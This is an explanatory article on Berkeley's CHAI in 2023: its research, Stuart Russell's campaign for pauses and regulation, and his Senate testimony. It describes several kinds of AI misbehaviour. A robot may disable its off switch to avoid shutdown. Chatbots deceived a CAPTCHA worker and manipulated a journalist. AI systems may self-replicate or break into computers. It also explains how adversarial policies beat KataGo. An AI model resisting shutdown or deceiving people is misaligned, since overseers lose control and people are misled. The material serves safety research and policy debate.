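# The Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2023: Stuart Russell's public campaign and Anca Dragan's move to Google DeepMind

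## What CHAI is and what its research found in 2023

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to build artificial intelligence that serves people and stays under their control. It opened in August 2016, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, awarded it $5.6 million that month, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Gifts from independent donors still supported it in 2023. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, founded and directs the centre. CHAI's *Our People* lists Anca Dragan among the faculty. She runs a Berkeley laboratory that studies how robots and people interact, and has also worked on recommender systems, the software that picks what people see online. She went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google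 DeepMind.

The centre aims, as Russell put it in *Progress Report* (2023), to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", whose safety and usefulness people can show by proof as well as by testing. Russell contrasts this with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down a fixed objective and build a machine to pursue it. The objective is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. People are bad at writing such rules, and a capable machine will pursue a faulty one just as effectively as a good one. CHAI's alternative is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which the machine's only objective is to serve a person's preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about them.

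### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a small two-player game to explain why uncertainty would make a machine safer. The game examines whether a machine would leave a person able to turn it off. Under the standard model, a machine that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the machine is off.

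In the game, a robot is considering one action but is unsure what it is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 on average. Waiting yields +6 on average if the person knows which case holds, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. So the robot does best, by its own objective, if it waits and lets the person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that, with a perfectly rational person, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

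People make mistakes, though. If the person errs with probability e, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. That falls to +2, the value of simply acting, at e = 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. Whenever the stakes are equal either way, the robot should defer as long as the person is less likely to be mistaken than it is. If it is 90% confident in the action, it should not defer to a person who errs more than one time in ten, and if it is certain, it should defer only to someone who never errs.

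Sometimes that is the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But it also means that safety depends on the robot not being overconfident. Their own model of human error is more optimistic than a constant e, because it makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and solves the game for any robot belief and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

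Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it provides, and that this loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledged that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what the person wants from that source, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who do not see the whole situation. All of this work is theory about a one-shot game, and it does not show how to train a real system to have the right amount of uncertainty.

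### An attack on superhuman Go programs

CHAI's most widely reported result of the period concerned existing AI systems, and Russell later cited it before the US Senate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They posted the first version in November 2022 and published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023.

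KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure then looks ahead from the current position. Go programmers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues built their attacker on the same design but trained it differently. It began with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own side of each game. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed to query that network but not to see its weights. A beginner would learn little from losing every game to the full-strength program, so they started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on, first to stronger versions and then to versions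 with more search.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games, but only against KataGo playing with little or no search. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass prematurely and trained a second attacker, which found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group.

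| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Extra search helps against the attack but is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and fell sharply just before the capture, often with only one move to go.

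People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in one set. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

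Russell presented all this as CHAI research in the progress report, but it was a collaboration between researchers mainly from MIT, Berkeley, McGill University with the institute Mila, and FAR AI, a non-profit whose founder, Adam Gleave, was a doctoral student at CHAI until 2023. Tony Wang of MIT invented the attacker's search method, Gleave managed the project, and Russell and Sergey Levine of Berkeley gave guidance and general feedback.

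KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions, beginning in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues at FAR AI, Mila and MIT (2024), tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then had run much longer. A new attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added examples of that attack to the training, but another new attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. A different attacker used an exploit without a ring, in which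 KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate defenders won 81% at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original architecture caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games against a ring attack.

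The defences made attacks harder, and protecting a program against one known attack was easy. But no defence in these experiments protected against an attacker that adapts, even though Go has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may do better. Wang and colleagues also allowed that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that a system which performs superbly on average will therefore be reliable in the worst case, a hope CHAI wants to replace with proof.

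### Why behaviour does not settle preferences

An assistance game relies on people's behaviour to reveal what they want. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much behaviour can reveal, even with unlimited data. This paper also appeared at ICML in 2023. Its five authors worked at Oxford, Melbourne, CHAI and FAR AI, and three were affiliated with CHAI when they contributed.

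The core difficulty is that many reward functions produce the same behaviour. Take a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, discount rewards that come later. Now pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Mathematicians call this potential shaping. Over a long run of steps, each γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s) of the following step, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The value of every course of action from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

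For example, suppose a household robot moves between a kitchen, where Φ is 10, and a hall, where Φ is 0, and let γ be 0.9. Under R′ the robot gets a bonus of 9 for entering the kitchen, which looks like a preference for kitchens. If it goes straight back to the hall, it loses 10, which is 9 after discounting and cancels the bonus. If it stays, it loses 1 at every step, and those losses also add up to 9 after discounting. A robot that follows R′ therefore behaves exactly like one that follows R, and an onlooker could not tell which of the two it has, however long they watched.

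Skalse and colleagues catalogued what each kind of evidence leaves open. Watching a perfect expert leaves the most, because perfect behaviour shows which action is best and not by how much. Comparisons are the evidence behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. The usual assumption about such judgments is that a person picks the second option over the first with probability

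exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two options and β measures how reliable the person is. Oddly, on this assumption a judge who makes mistakes is more informative than a flawless one. People slip more often when two options are close, so the frequency of slips reveals the size of the gap. From a flawless judge one learns only the order. Knowing that someone prefers A to B and B to C does not settle whether they would take B over a coin toss between A and C.

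The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. If a machine will work in the same environment where it learned, most of these data sources contain enough information to find the best behaviour, though flawless comparisons are a notable exception. The ambiguity can cause errors when the environment changes. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome X half the time and to Y the other half, and that each is truly worth 1. A reward function that scores X at 101 and Y at −99 has the same average, so an expert's behaviour cannot rule it out. If the machine then moves somewhere the action leads to Y nine times in ten, the action's true value is still 1, but that reward function puts it at −79. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a broad class of data, including expert demonstrations, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment works differently from the old. Comparisons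 of complete runs avoid this problem, but they still do not determine the reward for anything that could not happen in training.

These are best-case results, because they assume infinite data and a correct model of how people choose. Real people are not perfect experts, and they do not follow the formula above exactly. The proposed remedy is to combine different kinds of evidence, or evidence from several environments, so that one source can rule out reward functions that another leaves possible. For CHAI's programme, the theorems show that learning preferences is harder than it sounds, but they also give a reason for the machine to stay uncertain. A machine that settled on a single reward function would be overconfident in the unfamiliar situations where a person might need to switch it off.

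### Sorting large-scale risks by responsibility

Assistance games, in their basic form, involve one person and one machine. In June 2023, Russell and Andrew Critch, a research scientist at CHAI, argued that this is too narrow a picture of what could go wrong. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), short for "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI", sorts harms by whose actions lead to them, whether those people form a unified group, and what they intended.

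| Type | Who is responsible | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | Trading algorithms from many firms interact and crash the stock market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | A group that expected no major effect on society | An advice chatbot spreads to over half of young adults and nudges circles of friends into quitting their jobs |
| 3. Worse than expected | A group that expected a large effect and no serious risk | An email assistant earns more approval by making its users anxious |
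| 4. Wilful indifference | A group that foresaw harm as a side effect | A firm profits from problems that only its own product can solve |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Non-state actors who intend harm | Criminals fit delivery drones with explosives |
| 6. State weaponisation | States that intend harm | Armed drones kill people en masse |

The method comes from safety engineering, where a tree of yes-or-no questions guarantees that every failure fits into a category. Critch and Russell admit that completeness is easy to achieve, since even sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would miss none. Their scheme is useful only if it reveals dangers that other approaches overlook, and the main candidate is Type 1.

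Their longest story describes a "production web", which begins when companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do. Firms that automate fully become faster and cheaper, and they prefer to trade with other automated firms that can keep pace. Eventually mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies form a closed loop that needs nothing from people, each pursuing goals that its software picked up by imitating business leaders. Nobody can audit the loop, and by the time people agree that it is using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to shut it down easily. No one in the story meant any harm, and aligning each system with its owner would not obviously have prevented the outcome.

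The story is fiction, and Critch and Russell attach no probabilities to any of the six types. Their real-world example of Type 1, the "flash crash" of 2010, wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares within minutes, but people stepped in and reversed the damage. For the story to come true, regulators, customers and boards would all have to fail in the same way for years. Critch and Russell reply by pointing to the oil and tobacco industries, which people also built and then struggled to regulate.

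Russell and Critch propose regulating algorithms much as governments regulate food and drugs, with reports on large uses of computing power and an institution to monitor how automated systems interact worldwide. For Type 3 they turn to assistance games, but acknowledge that the approach can fail if designers specify the game wrongly, and that its simplest form ignores the possibility that a machine will change what people want. Russell had earlier offered one human and one machine as a model for humanity and all its machines, but he and Critch write here that this view "is not enough".

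*The AI risk repository* (2024) includes TASRA in its collection of AI risk classifications. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), TASRA has two gaps: it does not address how many people take part in causing a catastrophe, and it does not explicitly consider the killing of everyone.

### The centre's output and its work on language models

CHAI's own figures, from the progress report, cover May 2022 to April 2023 rather than the calendar year. For that period, Russell counted 32 papers by student researchers and four completed doctorates. The four graduates went to FAR AI, DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon and a postdoctoral post at Berkeley. The report is dated 31 May 2023 but describes CHAI's annual workshop of 16–18 June in the past tense, so someone evidently updated it later. The workshop drew over 200 people, its highest attendance to that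 point, and the alignment of large language models was one of its eight subjects.

Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, appear much more in the report's commentary than in its publication list. Russell wrote that they work on unknown principles and, like every kind of deep learning system, show severe vulnerabilities. The Go attack makes such vulnerabilities plausible but doesn't test for them, because KataGo is not a language model. Skalse and colleagues proved theorems about abstract environments, and TASRA contains no experiments. Most of the other papers on the list concern reinforcement learning, recommender systems or cooperation between agents. The clearest exceptions are two working papers that Lawrence Chan, a graduate student, wrote with others. One compares language models with people at predicting the next word, and the other is about the alignment problem in deep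 learning.

This work is more closely linked to RLHF than the titles suggest. Rachel Freedman, another graduate student, was already working with Russell and others on how a machine should learn a reward function from several teachers. CHAI reported that in 2024 Freedman gave a talk at Stanford that applied the choice of teachers to RLHF. In work the centre announced that year, other CHAI researchers studied what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what the system did. TASRA warns more generally that a system learning entirely from user feedback may do well partly by deceiving the user about how helpful it is. CHAI's work on cooperation also came to include language models. In December 2023, CHAI's *News* carried a paper on generative agents, which found evidence that contracts and negotiation can ease conflicts between each agent's interests and the group's.

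## The joint statements Russell backed, from the pause letter to Bletchley Park

Large language models were a small part of CHAI's research in 2023, but Russell's public campaign that year was mostly about them. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, on 14 March. On 20 March Russell attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to his progress report. An open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 is dated 22 March but became public about a week later.

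### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, the heads of several AI non-profits and Russell, who also signed it. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

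The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit them. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

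The signatories argued mainly that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They also quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grew. They said that point had come. As evidence that society can hold back a dangerous technology, they listed human cloning, inheritable changes to the human genome, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

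The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and eventually 31,810. Some early ones were false, because the text leaked early and pranksters added other people's names. The Future of Life Institute's May selection of prominent signatories includes Elon Musk, three research scientists at DeepMind, and several people from CHAI's circle besides Russell: its executive director Mark Nitzberg, Andrew Critch, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a CHAI affiliate. The selection does not include Dragan or the heads of the three laboratories that mattered most to the request, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

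### Why Russell signed

Russell's progress report lists eleven interviews and articles between 30 March and 17 April, in outlets from CNN to Beijing News. In the Guardian on 2 April, he argued that governments must step in if big technology firms refuse to see the risks (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm*, 2023). He explained his reasons most fully in a late April interview for Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast. He complained that people misread the letter as a ban on AI research. Its point, he said, was that technology moves fast and governments move slowly, so regulation needed time to catch up.

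A longer-term worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI) lay behind this. Russell uses the term for machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. People would have to keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. Russell called it irresponsible to build such machines before anyone knows how to keep that power, and compared it to generating nuclear energy from uncontained explosions because nobody had worked out how to build a reactor.

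Russell also argued that training may well give language models goals similar to people's. Developers train the models to imitate human writing, and people write in pursuit of goals, such as winning an election or persuading someone to marry them. A model that had acquired similar goals would be better at the imitation. Russell cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example. It called itself Sydney and spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave the advice and then declared its love again.

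That evidence is suggestive but weak. Russell conceded that other explanations were possible and that Roose had invited the chatbot to give free rein to its dark side, so it might simply have been imitating the character he asked for. Russell's other example was GPT-4 pretending to be visually impaired so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out. He called this "deliberate deception". The organisers' FAQ made only the more careful claim that people could prompt GPT-4 into tricking the worker.

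Russell was not much worried about GPT-4 escaping control, because current language models seemed to be bad at long-term planning. Misuse seemed much more feasible to him. Someone could have the model read a million people's social media and write each of them a message meant to weaken their support for Ukraine, "before lunch". If one message in ten worked, the sender could try 50 million people in the afternoon. The case for stopping at GPT-4 therefore rested mainly on the risks of building its successors and of giving hundreds of millions of people access to systems when nobody could say what was going on inside them.

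### The critics and the replies

The objection about present harms came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The letter's first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a joint response, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They were concerned about harms that were already happening and that resulted from the choices of people and companies. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told a reporter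 that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", and that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

On the definition, the Future of Life Institute replied that the computing power used in training is a good proxy for how powerful a system is, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It also said that present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers deserved attention too, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. The two concerns are compatible, and several of the letter's policy requests would help with both. But the pause itself would not have affected any system already in use, which is where these critics saw the problem, and the organisers had no real answer to that.

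Others thought a pause would be unfair or would backfire. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post, argues that the demand fell mainly on OpenAI and gave its competitors, including companies whose staff had signed, time to catch up. The organisers replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, but conceded that the governance work the pause was meant to allow would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped a pause would build political will and get competitors talking, a more modest aim than finishing safety protocols.

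Russell said some critics had called regulating AI impossible. He pointed to aircraft, cars and genetic engineering as counterexamples, and argued that a disaster would hurt the industry far more than rules would, citing the roughly tenfold fall in the number of new nuclear plants commissioned each year after the Chernobyl accident. But he also said that the nuclear industry had been regulated from the beginning, so Chernobyl is stronger evidence of the damage a disaster can do to an industry than of what happens without regulation.

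The genetics precedent has a similar difficulty. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restrict experiments on recombinant DNA, and both Russell and the organisers offered this as a model. But Russell also recalled that Paul Berg, who helped organise the meeting, had concluded in 2008 that regulation comes too late once commercial interests dominate the conversation. Commercial interests plainly dominated the conversation about AI by 2023, and Russell said in the same interview that technology companies were using their economic power to prevent regulation.

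When people said China would race ahead, Russell answered that China had just proposed stricter rules than the United States was ever likely to adopt. Those rules required a model's output to be true, which no language model could guarantee, so some people read them as a ban. Russell was also encouraged by Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. But Chinese companies kept releasing language models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

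Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, the day the letter came out, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that six months would be better than nothing. But he thought the real issue was what happens after AI reaches the "human-competitive" intelligence that the letter focused on, and in the title he called for shutting it all down. Russell's own position was closer to this than the letter's was, because he thought it irresponsible to build AGI before solving the problem of control, which gave him no particular reason to support resuming after six months.

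### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter text. Its one sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre kept it short on purpose. The *Statement on AI Risk* explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the centre wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared them. A longer text gives potential signatories more to disagree with, and the institute behind the pause letter had already admitted that not all signatories agreed with everything in it.

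Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, as did Russell, Dragan and Gillian Hadfield. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also named executives from Microsoft and Google, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the same day, counted more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals among the signatories.

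The statement mentions no pause, regulator or spending target and commits its signatories to nothing, so a laboratory head could sign it and still start a larger training run. But after May 2023 critics could no longer say that only outsiders to the industry believed in the risk of extinction, though they could still call that risk far-fetched. The statement also shifted the argument towards what the companies proposed to do about a danger they had acknowledged.

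The next day, Russell made a more specific complaint to CNN (2023), that nobody can tell whether large language models are safe because nobody understands how they work, whether they reason or whether they have goals of their own. He wanted to rebuild AI on a different foundation, which is CHAI's research programme in brief. According to CNN, that would still leave the danger of people using AI maliciously, and Russell also feared that people would come to depend on machines so much that they lost the incentive to learn.

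### Ditchley Park and Bletchley Park

In October 2023, Russell, Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, brought scientists from China and the West together at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. CHAI, FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation were partners in the event. The scientists' joint statement appeared in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

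It went well beyond a general warning:

- Governments should require registration of any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives.
- They should monitor large data centres, keep track of AI incidents, and make developers of the most advanced models submit to independent audits.
- They should define red lines. If a system crosses one, its operators must shut it down at once, along with every copy.
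- Developers of the most advanced models should show regulators, during training as well as before release, that their systems will not cross those lines.
- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

Some of this would be hard to carry out. A regulator can measure the computing power for a training run in advance, but nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain until it exists, so a rule about creating models above a capability threshold needs some way to predict them. Shutting down every copy is even harder once people have downloaded a model onto their own machines. The scientists asked governments to cooperate on creating the capacity to do this, which implies that it did not yet exist.

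The requirement to demonstrate safety was the most radical item. After the attack on KataGo, passing a set of tests seemed weak evidence that a system would never do something prohibited, and no one could prove this about a large language model. Read strictly, the requirement would have stopped the most advanced models until the science improved, with no six-month limit. Russell accepted this, saying in the announcement that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

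The signatories included Yao, both Zhangs (HongJiang Zhang chaired the Beijing Academy of AI) and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their support gave Russell a better answer to the objection about China than his reading of draft regulations had given him in April, although scientists cannot bind their governments or companies. None of the 19 signatories headed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

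*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper Russell and Dragan wrote with Bengio, Yao and others, made a similar case the same month. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, it covers large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. It also recommends that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. When a later version appeared in May 2024, Russell described it in a University of Oxford (2024) release as a consensus paper that called for strict government regulation rather than voluntary codes.

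Governments at Bletchley committed to much less. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks and to meet again, and the summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety chaired by Bengio. The declaration created no register of models, red lines or spending requirement. The American and Chinese governments endorsed the same description of the danger, as the scientists at Ditchley had wanted, but the declaration left each country to decide how to respond.

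### What became of the pause

No leading laboratory paused for six months. According to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), the successive calls to slow down had not made "the slightest difference". That seems right about training runs, but it leaves out any effect the letters had in bringing the subject to politicians' attention.

In October 2025 Fortune (2025) listed Russell among the signatories of a new Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. The prohibition would end only with broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and with strong public support. It has no fixed term and does not cover systems below superintelligence, including many that the 2023 letter would have stopped. The Decoder reported that Russell did not regard the proposal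 as a ban in the usual sense. That makes sense if the emphasis is on the conditions for ending the prohibition, which resemble the burden of proof that Russell had put on developers at Ditchley.

In February 2026 Russell told Fortune (2026) that, in his view, the chief executives of the main AI companies all wanted to disarm but none could do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out. The organisers of the pause letter had made a similar point in March 2023, writing that laboratories would probably like a pause but felt pressure to continue. If they were right, the laboratories could not easily comply with the letter's request to stop, and its fallback of a government moratorium was the more important demand.

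Employees of the companies took up that reasoning. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). About two weeks later it had 1,376, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. So did Dragan, by then a Google vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Micah Carroll, a CHAI graduate student in 2023 who had since joined OpenAI.

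Their request is weaker than the one Russell helped to draft. They asked for the means to slow down together if necessary, rather than for anyone to stop, including ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules, Fortune reported in July 2026. But these people were building the systems themselves, and they had a more specific concern, that AI might soon automate AI research and progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

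## Russell's testimony to the US Senate

On 25 July 2023, between the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, Russell testified under oath to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. Four days earlier, leading AI companies had announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The subcommittee's chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and wanted the hearing to help produce enforceable laws, according to the transcript in the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

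### The written argument

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, first discussed the opacity of deep learning. For most of AI's history, researchers built systems from parts they understood and could usually predict whether a change would help. In deep learning, developers adjust billions of numbers until a network performs well, and nobody can say what principles it operates on. Russell said such networks also fail in surprising ways, and his examples included image classifiers fooled by invisible changes to a few pixels and the attack on Go programs. He slightly overstated the Go example by saying that an average player could win this way, since Pelrine, who had done so, was an expert.

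He then repeated the argument he had made in April, that a model trained to imitate people's writing may acquire their goals. He now compared these goals to the separate languages that a multilingual model learns from mixed-language text. In his account, something in the conversation activates one goal, and the model then chooses words that advance it. The goals need not be consistent, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Nobody can inspect the network to find out which goals it has.

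This is a hypothesis, and Russell mostly qualified it with "may". It also treats training as if it were all imitation, although his testimony describes a later stage, RLHF, that rewards answers people rate highly. That stage has since grown in importance. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Russell's case does not depend on the imitation theory, because the more a model learns by maximizing a score, the more the danger resembles the failure of the standard model that he called the King Midas problem.

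Russell then estimated that AGI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living. This would mean roughly a tenfold increase in world output, with a present value of about $14 quadrillion (a permanent gain of $700 trillion a year, discounted at 5%). The figure assumes that the technology works and that its benefits reach everyone, so it is hardly a forecast. But it is large enough to explain the investment in AGI, because a company that expected to capture a ten-thousandth of it would still stand to gain $1.4 trillion. Russell called this potential gain a magnet whose pull strengthens as developers get closer.

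Russell turned last to the problem of control, which had also worried him when he signed the pause letter. He quoted Alan Turing's 1951 warning that we should expect such machines "to take control", and concluded that further progress towards AGI would probably create unacceptable risk at current levels of safety and understanding.

### What Russell proposed

Russell conceded that nobody could yet write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He also said that nobody could give developers an approved design whose safety was reasonably guaranteed, as regulators can for nuclear plants. He therefore asked for basic requirements, and acknowledged that a system might meet all of them and still do harm.

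Russell took the principle behind them from the regulation of aviation, medicines, nuclear power and sandwiches. Providers must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before they sell it, and the regulator does not have to show that it is dangerous. A government needs to know who is building what to apply such a rule, so Russell wanted it to license providers and to register hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. He thought this need not be a heavy burden, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 open every year.

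If a system did something unacceptable, its provider would have to withdraw it immediately and might also be fined. Russell's list of unacceptable behavior included copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists build biological weapons and defaming real people. At the hearing he added that the system should stay off the market until the company could demonstrate that it would never do it again. A company that could not do this might go out of business, and that risk would give it a strong reason to find out how its systems work or to build ones it can understand.

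Providers would also need a proven way to terminate a system, its copies and anything derived from it, and would have to do so if they detected, for example, self-replication. Such a law would ensure that an off switch exists, but it would not stop a capable system from interfering with the switch, which is the problem that CHAI's off-switch game addresses.

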